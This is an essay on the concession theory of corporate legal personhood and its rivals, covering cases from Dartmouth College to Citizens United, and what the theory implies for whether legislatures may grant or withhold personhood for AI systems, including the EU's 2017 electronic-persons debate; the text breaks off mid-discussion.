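# The Concession Theory of the Corporation and State Discretion over AI Personhood

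## What the concession theory says and how it differs from its rivals

The concession theory of the corporation holds that a corporation is a legal person only because the state has granted it that status. It is one position in an old debate about how a company, a university or a city can own land, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its two main rivals are the aggregate theory, which holds that a corporation is its members acting together by agreement under one name, and the real-entity theory, which holds that an organisation exists as a social fact before the law recognises it. The debate developed around monasteries, guilds, towns and trading companies. It has recently extended to artificial intelligence, because some lawyers and legislators reason that a state that chooses to make corporations legal persons may also choose whether to do the same for AI systems.

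### What a legal person is

"Person" is a technical term in law. The American scholar John Chipman Gray defined it in 1909 as "a subject of legal rights and duties", and the jurist John Salmond defined it at about the same time as "any being whom the law regards as capable of rights or duties". Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, treats this as the predominant definition and argues that it should say "or" rather than "and". Gray himself wrote that someone with rights but no duties, or duties but no rights, is still a person. A newborn baby, for example, is a legal person but has no legal duties.

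In law, a human being is a natural person, and any other legal person is a juridical person (also called "artificial" or "juristic"). Juridical persons include companies, cities and, in American law, ships. In *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality*, the philosopher John Dewey (1926) borrowed a neutral name for both kinds of person from the English legal historian F. W. Maitland, "right-and-duty-bearing unit". Maitland argued that many legal statements about x and y stay true whether x and y are two men, two corporations, or one of each. For example, a corporation can owe rent just as a man can, although it cannot marry.

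The legal philosopher Visa Kurki, whose argument Liebman sets out, criticizes this definition. If rights protect interests, then laws against cruelty give animals rights, yet judges refuse to call animals persons. If rights instead protect choices, then infants have none, yet every court treats an infant as a person. Kurki therefore describes personhood as a bundle of separate incidents, such as owning property, suing, making contracts and answering for crimes, none of which is necessary or sufficient by itself. An ordinary company is a person on both accounts, since it holds most of these incidents, but the accounts could give different results for something to which the law gave only one or two.

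### A grant, and not necessarily a fiction

The concession theory is a claim about where legal powers come from. A juridical person gets all its legal capacity from a grant by the state, and without the grant there is no juridical person. Dewey noticed that the claim involves little else. A concession theorist may believe that a guild is real, with its own customs and a life longer than any member's, or may have no opinion on the matter, but must deny that the guild can hold land or sue as a unit before the state has authorised it.

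Writers often merge the concession theory with the fiction theory, but the two address different questions. The fiction theory holds that only humans are persons in fact, and that the law treats a corporation as if it were a person. This explains what kind of thing a corporation is, but not who may decide that the law will treat it as a person.

The two theories also have different histories. Dewey, following the German historian Otto von Gierke, traced the fiction theory to Pope Innocent IV in the thirteenth century. Innocent reasoned that a cathedral chapter has neither a body nor a will, so the Church could not excommunicate it or find it guilty of a wrong. Penalties fell on the members individually instead. Dewey tied the concession theory to the later rise of the national state, whose rulers saw religious orders, communes and guilds as rivals. The quickest way for them to gain supremacy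 was to treat every lesser organisation as a conspiracy unless the state had expressly granted its powers.

Some critics have gone further and argued that the two theories contradict each other. Dewey reports an objection from Arthur Machen, an American lawyer who wrote on corporate personality in 1910 and 1911, that if the state has created the corporation, the corporation exists and so cannot be a mere figment of the legal imagination. As Machen put it, "an artificial lake is not an imaginary lake". The English jurist Frederick Pollock tried to resolve the conflict by deriving "fiction" from the Latin *fingere* in the sense of making, not feigning.

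Machen's objection works against anyone who claims both that the state created the corporate person and that no such person exists. It is weaker against a careful fiction theorist, who can answer that the state created only a rule, which is real, requiring courts to treat a group of people and their successors as if they were one person. So one can consistently hold both the concession and fiction theories, but neither entails the other.

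Many jurists held both the fiction theory and the concession theory. The most influential was Friedrich Carl von Savigny, the leading German writer on Roman law in the first half of the nineteenth century. Gindis (2009), in *From Fictions and Aggregates to Real Entities*, connects Savigny's fiction theory with his view that a right comes from its holder's power of choice. Groups have no will, so on this view a corporation can hold rights only by a fiction, and Savigny required the state to authorize that fiction before anyone could rely on it.

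### From royal charters to *Dartmouth College*

In England the grant was for centuries a literal document. According to the legal scholar Ernst Freund, whom Dewey quotes, late medieval lawyers held, somewhat vaguely, that a communal organisation was illegal unless it had long usage or a royal licence behind it. From the fifteenth century at the latest, they added a technical doctrine that no group has the capacity to act as a body corporate without positive authorisation. Kings, and later parliaments, authorised one body at a time, by charter or special act. Freund also explained that governments liked the arrangement because a charter could carry restraints that would have been hard to impose on individuals acting for themselves.

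One such charter led to the best-known statement of the theory in American law. Eleazar Wheelock, a Connecticut clergyman, had run a charity school for Native American children since about 1754, using his own money and donations. He asked for incorporation so that the school could hold lands and bequests securely. In December 1769 George III made twelve trustees "one body corporate and politic" under the name of the Trustees of Dartmouth College, with perpetual succession and the power to fill their own vacancies. In 1816 the New Hampshire legislature turned the college into a university, raised the number of trustees to twenty-one, let the governor and council appoint the new ones, and placed the trustees under a board of twenty-five overseers. The old trustees sued over the college's records, seal and account books.

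In *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the US Supreme Court ruled for the trustees. Chief Justice John Marshall described a corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". Because only the law had created it, he wrote, a corporation had only the properties its charter gave it, either explicitly or because it could not exist without them. According to *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021), earlier scholars concentrated on these two sentences. Read alone, they suggest that the legislature should have won.

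Marshall drew the opposite conclusion. He replied that nobody had ever asserted, and no authority supported, the principle that a government gains a right to change the purposes of a corporation's property by giving the corporation the power to hold it. He described a charter as an exchange. Donors bring a useful project and the money for it, and the government considers the proposal and accepts the benefit to the public as full compensation for the privilege of incorporation. It therefore has no ground for demanding control as well. The charter was thus a contract between the donors, the trustees and the Crown, to whose obligations New Hampshire had succeeded. Because the federal Constitution forbids the states to impair the obligation of contracts, the acts of 1816 were void.

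New Hampshire was therefore bound by the Constitution, not by anything in the nature of corporations. Marshall conceded that the British Parliament could have annulled the charter the day after the king granted it, and that nobody would have questioned its power to do so, even though everyone would have called the act perfidy. The case leaves intact the concession theory's account of how corporations originate, but shows that the theory does not imply, as people readily conclude, that whoever creates a legal person may afterwards remake it at will.

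Justice Joseph Story, in a separate opinion, suggested how legislatures could avoid this result. If a legislature wants authority to change a charter, he wrote, "it must be reserved in the grant". The Massachusetts court had already said much the same, but legislatures took up Story's remark. According to a later Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw, many states then wrote into their statutes or constitutions a general provision making all future charters subject to alteration, amendment or repeal. New York's 1828 statute, which the Court quoted in the 1872 case *Miller v. State*, on Justia, let the legislature alter, suspend or repeal any later charter at its discretion. The reservation became a standard term of the bargain, and anyone who incorporated under such a law had accepted it in advance.

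### The corporation as its members

The aggregate theory became popular in the second half of the nineteenth century. Its defenders hold that a corporation is a group of natural persons, usually the shareholders, who have agreed to act under one name. Gindis classes it as a variant of the fiction theory, since on both views only the individuals exist. Aggregate theorists, however, emphasise the agreement and regard the state's part in it as small.

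Economists revived the idea in the 1970s. In 1976, Michael Jensen and William Meckling described the firm as a "nexus of contracts", meaning a common party with whom suppliers of labour, money and materials each make a contract. If *n* people all contract with one another, they need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 contracts, but if each contracts with a single central party, they need only *n*. Forty people would therefore need 40 contracts instead of 780. Jensen and Meckling added that the central party is a legal fiction and that thinking of the firm as an individual is a serious mistake. The American company-law scholar Stephen Bainbridge holds the same view today, writing that "corporations do not do things, people do."

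Gindis replies that a word cannot be a party to a contract. Reducing 780 contracts to forty requires a forty-first party, distinct from the forty, whom the courts will treat as bound. If that party is only shorthand for the forty, only contracts among individuals remain, and Gindis accuses the economists of switching between the two descriptions. The charge seems fair, and it suggests a role for the state, because someone has to make the forty-first party's signature legally binding.

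In 1979, Robert Hessen, of the Hoover Institution, argued against the belief that corporations are creatures of the state and therefore properly subject to its regulation. According to *Corporations*, a summary of Hessen's article, that belief rests on three features that look like privileges: entity status, perpetual life and limited liability. Hessen called entity status, the treatment of the corporation as a single unit, a legal convenience that partnerships also enjoy. Perpetual life means only that the founders need not renew their articles at fixed intervals. He explained limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, as an implied term in the corporation's dealings with its lenders, who know the rule and can set their interest rates accordingly.

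Contract explains a good deal about corporations, but it does not explain how members' limited liability can bind people who never dealt with them, such as a pedestrian hit by a company's van. Hessen answered that the rule making employers liable for their employees' wrongs is itself a matter of convenience, so limiting it does corporations no special favour. That may be right, but then courts and legislatures set those limits, not the parties.

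### The organisation as a social fact

Gierke, whose history Dewey relied on, was also the chief opponent of Savigny's fiction theory. He held that a group has a will, which Savigny had denied. Maitland brought the doctrine into English in 1900, in the introduction to his translation of part of Gierke's work, where he described the corporation as "a living organism and a real person" with a will of its own. On this view, the state recognises the group-person rather than creating it.

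Few later defenders kept the idea of a group mind. Machen, the critic of the fiction theory, separated two claims that Gierke and Maitland had treated as one: that a corporation is an entity distinct from the sum of its members, and that this entity is a person. He accepted the first claim but thought the entity's personality was a metaphor or a legal fiction. Freund thought an association was real enough if it had unity, distinctiveness and an identity that lasted as its members changed. By 1947 Adolf Berle, an American authority on corporations, was arguing that the true entity is the enterprise, not its incorporation papers.

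The most developed recent version of real entity theory comes from Eva Micheler, a company law scholar at the London School of Economics, who published a book on it in 2021. Micheler and Chim (2025) restate the argument in *Real Entity Theory Without Metaphysics*. They argue that people adapt their behaviour to their social setting. When people work together, they form shared routines, procedures and a culture, which newcomers learn and pass on, so the structure outlasts any particular members. That structure leads people to do things they would not otherwise do. An organisation is therefore real in its consequences, although nobody can see or touch it and human beings perform every act done in its name.

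Micheler and Chim support this with studies of organisations. Warren Boeker followed fifty-three semiconductor firms and found that their founders' initial strategies tended to persist. Diane Vaughan traced the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* to a NASA culture that had come to accept signs of danger as normal, rather than to any one person's breach of the rules. These findings are good evidence that organisations shape conduct, but they do not show who confers legal personality, and Micheler and Chim do not claim that they do.

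Susan Watson, a company-law scholar who defends a concession view, objects that a company comes into being when someone completes the statutory process, whether or not any organisation stands behind it. A shelf company, which an agent registers and keeps unused until a buyer wants it, is a full legal person with no staff, routines or business. Micheler and Chim accept this. They distinguish the organisation, which is a social fact, from the company, which is a legal vehicle that only incorporation under a statute can create. They argue that lawmakers shaped the vehicle to suit organisations, much as the human body explains the dimensions of a chair even though people also stand on chairs and pile books on them. In *Corporate rights and obligations* (2025), Micheler uses the theory to justify giving organisations rights and duties separate from those of their participants. The theory explains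 why the law should have juridical persons and what they should be like. Unlike Gierke's theory, it is consistent with the concession theory on who creates them.

### One club, three accounts

Suppose forty people found a rowing club. They buy a hall, and for twelve years they hire it out for weddings and run a bar without registering anything. Under English law, a few members hold the hall as trustees for the rest, and the officers sign the bar's contracts. In the thirteenth year, the members register the club as a company and the trustees transfer the hall to it.

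A concession theorist says that registration created a new legal person, which then owned the hall. Until then there had been only forty people, a trust and some contracts. An aggregate theorist sees the same forty people before and after registration. They have changed the terms on which they deal with one another and with outsiders, and "the club" is still shorthand for them. A real-entity theorist says the club already existed before registration, with its own rota, committee and way of doing things. Gierke would have said that the state had finally recognised an existing person, while Micheler's account is that an existing organisation acquired a new legal vehicle.

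The theories differ on who owes an old debt. Suppose the club still owes a brewer for beer delivered in its tenth year. If the company is a new person, it never bought the beer, and the debt stays with whoever was liable before unless the company takes it on. This is close to the ordinary English rule that a contract made before a company existed does not bind the company. On the aggregate theory, the same people owe the money throughout. On Gierke's theory, the debtor is the same person under a new description, which is hard to reconcile with the English rule. Micheler can accept the rule and still regard the club's continuity as a reason for lawmakers to provide a way to transfer debts to the company.

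The aggregate theory has more trouble explaining how a corporation stays the same as its members change. After thirty years, none of the club's original forty members may be left, yet the same club still owns the hall. The economist Armen Alchian was willing to say that the arrival of a new stockholder creates a new firm. That view fits poorly with a thirty-year mortgage on the hall, because the bank has the same borrower throughout.

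Even during its twelve unregistered years, the club could have counted as a person under some statutes. Dewey notes that the British Interpretation Act of 1889 made "person" in later statutes include "any body of persons corporate or unincorporate", unless a contrary intention appeared. A concession theorist can reply that Parliament had granted this status too, while a real-entity theorist can say that Parliament had recognized a person that already existed. Maitland had not heard of the provision having any practical effect.

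### When anyone can have a charter

The main objection to the concession theory is that its factual basis no longer holds. Marshall described a government that examines a proposal and decides whether the public benefit justifies a charter. During the nineteenth century, American states moved to general incorporation, which lets anyone form a corporation by filing the required papers, without a special act. New York's banking act of 1838 let any number of persons associate to establish a bank, and its railroad act of 1850 did the same for railways. Hessen argued that incorporation had become automatic, leaving the state no independent role, and that legal theory did not yet reflect the change. Watson herself says that incorporation has "shifted from being a concession to being a right".

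A defender of the concession theory can reply that a standing statutory offer is still a grant. If a council issues a parking permit to every resident who fills in a form, the clerk has no discretion, but the council is still the source of the permits and can change the conditions or end the scheme. Legislatures kept the same power over corporations, though their discretion moved from individual cases to the general rules. The New York constitution quoted in *Miller v. State*, for example, preferred general laws to special acts but allowed the legislature to alter or repeal both.

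Hessen's side needs a different comparison, such as birth registration, in which an official only records an existing fact. The test is what happens without registration. An unregistered child still has a child's rights, but the members of an unregistered club cannot limit their liability to the pedestrian, or stop a member's private creditors from pursuing that member's share of the hall, just by agreeing to call the club a company. They need a rule that binds outsiders, which in modern company law comes from a statute. General incorporation shows that the state has stopped choosing among applicants, but not that they could do without the statute.

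## The argument from the state's grant to free choice over AI

A lawyer who accepts that corporations exist by grant can go on to make a much broader claim about AI. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A corporation is a legal person only because the state has granted it that status.
2. The same holds for every other non-human candidate, including an AI system.
3. The grant does not require any particular property, such as a mind or human members, in the thing that receives it.
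4. Whoever may make the grant may also refuse it or attach conditions to it.

Therefore, the legislature may freely confer legal personhood on AI systems or withhold it.

The freedom to confer personhood depends heavily on premise 3, because a legislature cannot grant personhood to anything it likes if only certain kinds of recipient can hold it. The freedom to withhold personhood depends more on premises 2 and 4.

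### Who holds which premise

Premise 1 is the concession theory itself, which Marshall stated in *Dartmouth College* and Watson defends today. Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, comes close to holding both premises 1 and 2. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020), he wrote that recognition as a legal person remains in practice "in the gift of the State", and that the fiction and concession theories could accommodate AI systems. He repeats the first point in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), but thinks legislatures should not use this power at present.

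The legal philosopher Richard Tur gave a well-known formulation of premise 3 in 1987, when he called legal personality an "empty slot". David Gunkel and Jordan Wales apply the same idea to AI. In a passage quoted in Kurki's *Legal Personhood* (2023), they write that an AI becomes a legal person if a head of state, legislature or court decides that it is one, whatever the AI is like. Justice William Rehnquist and the campaign-finance lawyer Tom Moore, whose defenses of premise 4 are discussed below, wrote about corporations, not AI. None of these people makes the whole argument.

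### Humans behind the person

Premise 2 adds AI systems to a list of juridical persons that already includes companies, cities and, in New Zealand, a river. The usual objection is that corporations are made up of people. Chesterman argues that one can ultimately trace a corporation's decisions to human agents and shareholders, whereas an AI system is an artefact whose actions may be opaque even to its makers. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim damages from the car, even if the car owned nothing.

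This is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that the state lacks the power. Some Indian temples and New Zealand's Whanganui River are legal persons without shareholders or members. Human managers or guardians act for them, so an AI system that acted for itself would still be new. A legislature could respond by requiring the system to hold assets or insurance. Chesterman observed in 2020 that if a central fund paid the damages, the scheme would amount to compulsory insurance and the AI's "personality" would be a formality.

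The argument faces a more serious difficulty if an AI system has interests of its own, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. Legislatures make companies legal persons because doing so is useful to human beings. Chesterman calls such reasons instrumental and distinguishes them from inherent reasons, which appeal to the moral worth of the candidate. There are inherent reasons to recognize human beings as legal persons. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights treats recognition as a person before the law as everyone's right, not as a privilege that governments grant when convenient. An AI with interests would resemble a natural person in this respect, so the company would be a poor guide to its treatment. Chesterman sees no evidence that any existing system has experiences, and he does not accept fluent conversation as evidence, but he wants the law to leave the question open.

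Even then, the state might have the legal power to refuse, but the history of slavery shows that a lawful refusal could still be wrong. In the American South before the Civil War, enslaved people could not make legally enforceable contracts, and their owners could sell them. Yet, as Kurki notes, prosecutors could charge them with crimes, and they could appeal their convictions. The law treated them as persons when it punished them and as property for most other purposes. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the US Supreme Court held that Black people descended from slaves could not be citizens under the Constitution. Legislators and judges had the legal authority to deny these people the status of persons, but doing so was a grave wrong.

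Legal philosophers disagree about how to describe that wrong. John Finnis, a defender of natural law, holds that the judges in *Dred Scott* also failed as judges, because law exists for the sake of persons and a court should begin from a true account of who they are. A legal positivist, who separates what the law is from what it ought to be, can say that the law of slavery was both valid and evil. The power to deny personhood does not justify the denial on either view.

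Chesterman warns that equating AI systems with oppressed humans risks trivialising the achievement of human rights. The argument here does not depend on that comparison, because its conclusion is only that the state's power to refuse personhood does not show that it does no wrong by refusing. Whether any AI system has interests that a refusal could harm is a separate question.

### An empty slot or a bundle

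Tur's full remark was that anything that can have rights or duties can fill the empty slot, which leaves open what can have them. Kurki uses the term "Anything-Goes View" for the position that the law can make virtually anything a person, and tests it with a sip of coffee he took on 26 June 2022. A legislature could pass an act declaring that sip a legal person, but it would be hard to understand what the act meant. Gunkel and Wales might reply that a valid statute settles the matter. Kurki answers that a legislature decides which rules are valid, but scholars still have to work out what those rules do. For example, a valid statute may call a river a person, but analysis may show that it gives powers only to the river's human guardians.

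Kurki sorts the incidents in his own bundle theory of personhood into passive and active ones:

| | What the incidents include | Who typically holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity; owning property; not being owned; standing to sue; being the victim of a crime or of a legal harm | Infants and adults |
| Active | Making contracts and other legal decisions without a representative; responsibility in criminal law and tort | Adults of sound mind |

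Passive incidents require no ability to act, so a baby can own a house and sue through a guardian. Active incidents require some grasp of what contracts and duties are.

An AI that can act but cannot be harmed would be in roughly the opposite position to the baby. Suppose it could negotiate a lease, keep to the terms and change its behaviour when a penalty became likely, although nothing was good or bad for it. It could use a power to make contracts, but a right to life or liberty would not protect any interest of its own. Kurki thinks punishing such a system could make sense as deterrence, even if it could not deserve punishment. Chesterman points out, however, that a fine would influence only a system programmed to pursue economic gain.

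Property is an awkward case because an AI cannot pay compensation unless it has something to pay with, and Kurki classes ownership as a passive incident. He also prefers the interest theory of rights, on which a right protects some interest of its holder, and this AI has no interests. His distinction between a legal person and a legal platform, which is a set of rights and duties held together under one name, offers part of a solution. Jane Smith has one platform under her own name and can set up another, Jane Smith, Inc., which she can later sell. A legislature could let an AI control a platform of its own. The legislature could also decide how far to separate the platform from the owner's affairs, whether the owner may cancel the AI's contracts, and who pays when something goes wrong.

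Kurki does not fully settle whether an AI of this kind would be a person. He writes that we cannot ascribe personhood to something without at least ascribing interests to it, which would exclude the AI. Elsewhere he lists AI systems as a possible third case alongside sentient beings and groups capable of acting. If having interests is required, the AI would run a platform as a manager runs a company, without being a legal person itself.

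Virginia's law on delivery robots gives a robot on a pavement "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". Gunkel reads this literally. Kurki reads it as shorthand that saves the drafters from repeating the traffic rules, and notes that the same statute gives rights to bicycles. A driver who crushed a robot would presumably compensate its owner. The robot has almost none of the incidents in the bundle, so the statute does not make it a person in Kurki's sense.

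Dewey also set a limit on legal personhood, although he is sometimes read as supporting premise 3 because he wrote that "person" signifies what the law makes it signify. He argued that trees and molecules behave the same way whether or not anyone ascribes rights to them, while some individuals and groups act differently, or have different social consequences, depending on their rights and duties. An AI that adjusted its conduct to its liabilities would easily pass this test. It is less clear whether a newborn would pass, since a newborn behaves the same either way. If what guardians and courts do on the newborn's behalf counts, a river with guardians would pass as well.

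Premise 3 is therefore true of legislation but doubtful as an account of personhood. A legislature can grant personhood without examining the recipient, but which parts of the grant have any effect depends partly on the recipient's properties.

### Refusing the grant and attaching conditions

A legislature that never creates a new kind of legal person is easier to defend than one that creates such a person and then limits its rights. American courts have dealt with these limits in cases about corporations for more than a century.

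In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), a federal grand jury investigating tobacco companies ordered an officer of one company to produce its papers. The Supreme Court held that the company could not rely on the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination. Applying the concession theory, it reasoned that a corporation was "a creature of the State" and that the state could inspect its records to see whether it had abused its powers. In the same opinion, the Court held that the Constitution did protect the company against unreasonable searches, and that this order was far too broad. Here it used something close to the aggregate theory, describing the corporation as an association of individuals who had not given up every constitutional protection by organising.

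Rehnquist took the concession theory further in his dissent in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978). Massachusetts had barred banks and business corporations from spending money to influence referendums that did not materially affect their business. The majority struck down the law, reasoning that the First Amendment protects speech on public questions even when the speaker is a corporation. Rehnquist relied on Marshall's description of the corporation as an artificial being. In his view, a business corporation had only the rights its charter gave it and those incidental to its purpose, and it did not need political speech to trade. Yet he accepted that some constitutional rights come with the grant, since a state that lets a corporation own property implicitly promises not to take that property without due process.

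*Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010) went further against his view. The Court struck down a federal ban on independent election spending by corporations and rejected the argument that limited liability and other legal advantages justified it. The majority wrote that a state cannot require corporations to give up First Amendment rights in exchange for those advantages. This contradicts the claim that a power to refuse incorporation includes a power to impose any condition on it.

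Opponents of that decision have since tried to have states leave political spending out of the powers they give corporations, instead of forbidding it. Moore, a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress, a think tank, proposed this approach. Mabie (2026) reports in *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* that Moore calls corporations "creatures of state law" and argues that no case has ever required a state to give them the capacity to spend in politics. Montana voters approved Initiative 194, which follows this approach, by 65% to 34% on 3 November 2026. Opponents of the initiative sued in federal court the same day. The measure takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court blocks it.

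Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, has declined to defend the initiative because he believes it infringes free speech (O'Neil, 2026, *Knudsen won't defend I-194's constitutionality*). The group behind the measure then asked to defend it in his place (O'Brien, 2026, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban*). In May 2026, Hawaii enacted a similar law, Act 11, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Opponents have filed two federal suits against it, one on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. As of 13 November, *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (Wing, 2026) lists no ruling on whether to block the law.

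Moore is right that the Supreme Court has not decided this exact question, but the challengers seem to have the stronger case. In 2012, the Court summarily reversed a Montana decision upholding an older state ban on corporate election spending, and removing the power to spend has much the same effect as forbidding the spending. Reason's *Hawaii's end run around ‘Citizens United’ faces a First Amendment roadblock* (2026) criticises Hawaii for relabelling speech as a power that the state can revoke. Both laws also exempt news organisations, which makes them look more like rules about speech than neutral definitions of corporate powers. Rehnquist's answer to that point was that press freedom is incidental to the purpose of a newspaper company. Hawaii's law has a further weakness because it covers out-of-state companies, which get their powers from other states.

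These cases do not limit a state's freedom to refuse personhood to AI. A system that has never held rights under state law loses none when the legislature does nothing. A state could have more difficulty granting personhood with conditions. If it let AI systems own money and make contracts but barred them from commenting on elections, a court would have to decide whether *Citizens United* applied. A lawyer for the state could argue that corporate speech rights ultimately belong to a corporation's members, and that an AI has none. The reasoning in *Bellotti* is less helpful to the state, because it starts from the speech's value to the public rather than the speaker's identity.

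### Four meanings of "may"

The conclusion that a legislature "may" confer or withhold AI personhood can mean at least four things. It may mean that the act is conceptually possible, so that there is something for the law to confer. Kurki's example of a sip of coffee fails this test, while an AI system that can make contracts probably passes it for some incidents of personhood. It may also mean that the legislature has the legal power to pass the statute. National parliaments and American state legislatures generally have that power over private law, but government departments and city councils usually do not.

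Where judges can strike down legislation, having the power to pass a law doesn't guarantee that the constitution permits it. Montana's voters had the power to pass Initiative 194, but a federal court may still hold it void. A law can also be constitutional and morally wrong, as state laws enforcing slavery were before the Thirteenth Amendment prohibited it in 1865.

Chesterman distinguishes these meanings more clearly than most. He argued in 2026 that most legal systems could confer personality on AI, that none must, and that all should at present refrain. "Could" is a claim about legal power, and "none must" means that no legal system is now obliged to recognise an AI. "Should refrain" is a judgement of policy and morality, based mainly on his fear that companies would use AI persons to avoid blame. He would rather make AI systems traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require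 financial security against harm. If an AI system needs a corporate structure, he would apply the rules that already bind other companies.

That position is consistent, and it shows that someone can accept nearly all of the argument from the state's grant without thinking the choice is arbitrary. But it depends on current facts. An AI system with enough assets to pay for the harm it caused would weaken his main practical objection, and an AI with interests would provide a reason for recognition that he has not found so far.

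### What the rival theories imply

The aggregate theory treats a corporate person as shorthand for its members, so it offers little basis for the personhood of an AI that has none. Chesterman regards it as the theory least applicable to AI. An aggregate theorist would focus on the people who own the AI, run it or deal with it. The AI might become a party to their agreement if it could make its own promises, but then it would already need the standing that the theory was supposed to explain.

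The real-entity theory could support an AI's claim to personhood. Someone who followed Gierke in treating personality as a fact that the state recognises might say the same of an AI with stable aims and a continuing identity. A state that refused to recognise the AI would then be making a factual mistake as well as a policy choice. The version that Micheler and Chim defend gives less support, because it leaves the creation of legal persons to statute. A company full of AI agents might develop shared routines like those of a human organisation, but this would support personhood for the company rather than for each agent.

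Dewey argued that jurists had used each of these theories for opposite ends. Some gave trade unions a real personality to make them liable for damage, and others did so to strengthen them against outside control. Jurists also treated unions as mere collections of individuals, both to hinder collective bargaining and to keep union property out of claimants' reach. Dewey thought that even the concession theory could enlarge corporate power, if a legislature granted a broad charter and the courts read it generously.

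The debate over AI largely supports his view. The claim that personhood comes from the state supports Gunkel and Wales's argument that an AI could be a legal person, but it equally supports legislators who want to deny that status to every AI. In *Citizens United*, Justice Antonin Scalia defended corporate speech as the speech of people who had associated, but the same view of the corporation counts against personhood for a machine with no members.

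Dewey's argument is limited, however, because the theories still affect which legal claims are available. Suppose no statute recognises a particular AI system as a person. A lawyer who follows Gierke can ask a court to recognise a person who already exists. A lawyer who holds the concession theory has no such argument and must persuade the legislature, which will need some other reason to grant or refuse personhood.

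## Granting personhood: the European Parliament in 2017 and Argentina in 2026

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider whether some robots should one day become legal persons. The request created no legal status, and the Parliament had no power to create one. Many people nevertheless took the request for a grant of personhood, or for the start of one.

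### From Delvaux's draft to paragraph 59(f)

Mady Delvaux, a socialist member from Luxembourg, drafted the Parliament's report on robots and civil law. Her draft of May 2016 suggested a status of "electronic persons" with specific rights and obligations, including an obligation to make good any damage they caused. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the version adopted by the full chamber, omits the mention of rights and puts the status off to "the long run". It defines electronic persons by one duty, that of being "responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

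That sentence is paragraph 59(f), the last of six options that the Commission was to study before proposing a law. The other five are compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, limited liability for makers and owners who pay into the fund, the choice between one general fund and several, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. Together they would already have given a robot a registered number, a pool of money and a published limit on liability for property damage. Kurki's term "legal platform" fits this arrangement. Electronic personhood would mainly have let a victim sue the robot without first working out whether the manufacturer, programmer or owner was to blame.

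The rest of the resolution gives the idea little support. Parliament wrote in paragraph 56 that, at least for the present, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. In an annex on the contents of the proposed directive, it called for compulsory insurance and a fund but never mentioned electronic persons. The case for electronic personhood rested on a claim that existing rules could not identify who should pay when a robot made its own decisions. Yet Parliament accepted in the same resolution that manufacturers, owners and users could face strict liability. A victim would then have to prove the damage and its cause but not anyone's carelessness, so the gap in the law was narrower than the argument required.

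### Who could have made the grant

Parliament acted under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets a majority of all Parliament's members ask the Commission for a legislative proposal. With 751 seats, Parliament needed 376 votes. The Commission may decline if it gives reasons.

Parliament's own accounts of the vote differ. The official summary, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, records that members adopted the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. Parliament's press service announced 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions. The figures, which total 609 and 604, could come from two votes in the same sitting, but both accounts give them for the resolution as a whole, and the discrepancy remains unexplained. Both counts pass the threshold. Because members were voting on a text of 68 paragraphs, the counts don't measure support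 for electronic persons in particular.

It is harder to say whether the European Union could have created such a person. In the *Daily Mail* case (1988), a British holding company wanted to move its central management to the Netherlands while remaining a British company, largely to avoid British tax on a sale of assets. The Court of Justice held that the Treaty gave the company no right to do so without the British Treasury's consent. The Court explained that companies are creatures of law and, as Community law then stood, of national law. This is the concession theory with a national legislature as the grantor.

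The Court had referred to the law at that time, which left room for the EU to grant legal personality itself, and it has since done so. A 2001 regulation created the European company, or *Societas Europaea*, which becomes a legal person when a national registry enters it. A 2003 regulation created the European cooperative society. Parliament challenged the legal basis of the 2003 regulation and lost in 2006. The Court held that a law does not harmonize national laws if it adds a new European form and leaves the national forms unchanged. The regulation therefore had to be based on a residual Treaty power that requires every government to agree.

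In 2017 the European Parliament asked for a directive under Article 114, the power to approximate national laws. Such a directive might have required each member state to create electronic persons in its own law. A single European form of electronic personhood would probably have needed unanimity, which was never likely. Any member state could have passed its own legislation, subject to its constitution and EU law, but none did.

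### An open letter against every existing model

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics published an open letter urging the European Commission to reject legal personhood for robots. They argued that Parliament had overestimated what robots could do and was wrong to think that victims would be unable to prove liability. They also argued that no existing model of legal status would fit a robot.

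They wrote that under the natural person model, a robot would acquire human rights, such as rights to dignity and to pay, which would conflict with the rights of human beings. The company model would require humans to represent and direct the robot, and an autonomous robot has none. The trust model, in which one person manages property for another's benefit, would still need a human trustee and would leave the liability problem unsolved.

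Someone who thinks the state may invent a new model can accept all of this. The companies of 1800 did not fit the model of the general incorporation statute either, and legislatures wrote new rules for them. A statute could let a robot hold a fund and be sued without giving it a right to dignity or pay, since a legislature need not grant all of Kurki's incidents of personhood together. It could also require a human representative. The letter is awkward on this point because it counts the absence of a human against the company model and the presence of a human against the trust model. The signatories could reply that a robot with a responsible human behind it doesn't need a status of its own. That is a good argument, but it concerns whether the grant would be useful, not whether the state has the power to make it.

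### A defendant that owns nothing

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had made the argument in that form a year earlier, in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They accepted that a legal system could make a purely synthetic entity a person and choose which rights and duties it had. But they opposed doing so because they saw no moral reason for it, and they thought it would let people use robots to shield themselves from liability and leave those injured by robots without a remedy.

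Legal persons sometimes cannot pay their debts. The International Tin Council, an organisation of governments that bought tin to keep up its price, ran out of money in 1985 with enormous debts. Its creditors sued the member states. In 1989 the House of Lords held that the states did not owe the money under English law, because the Council was a separate legal person and the debts were its own.

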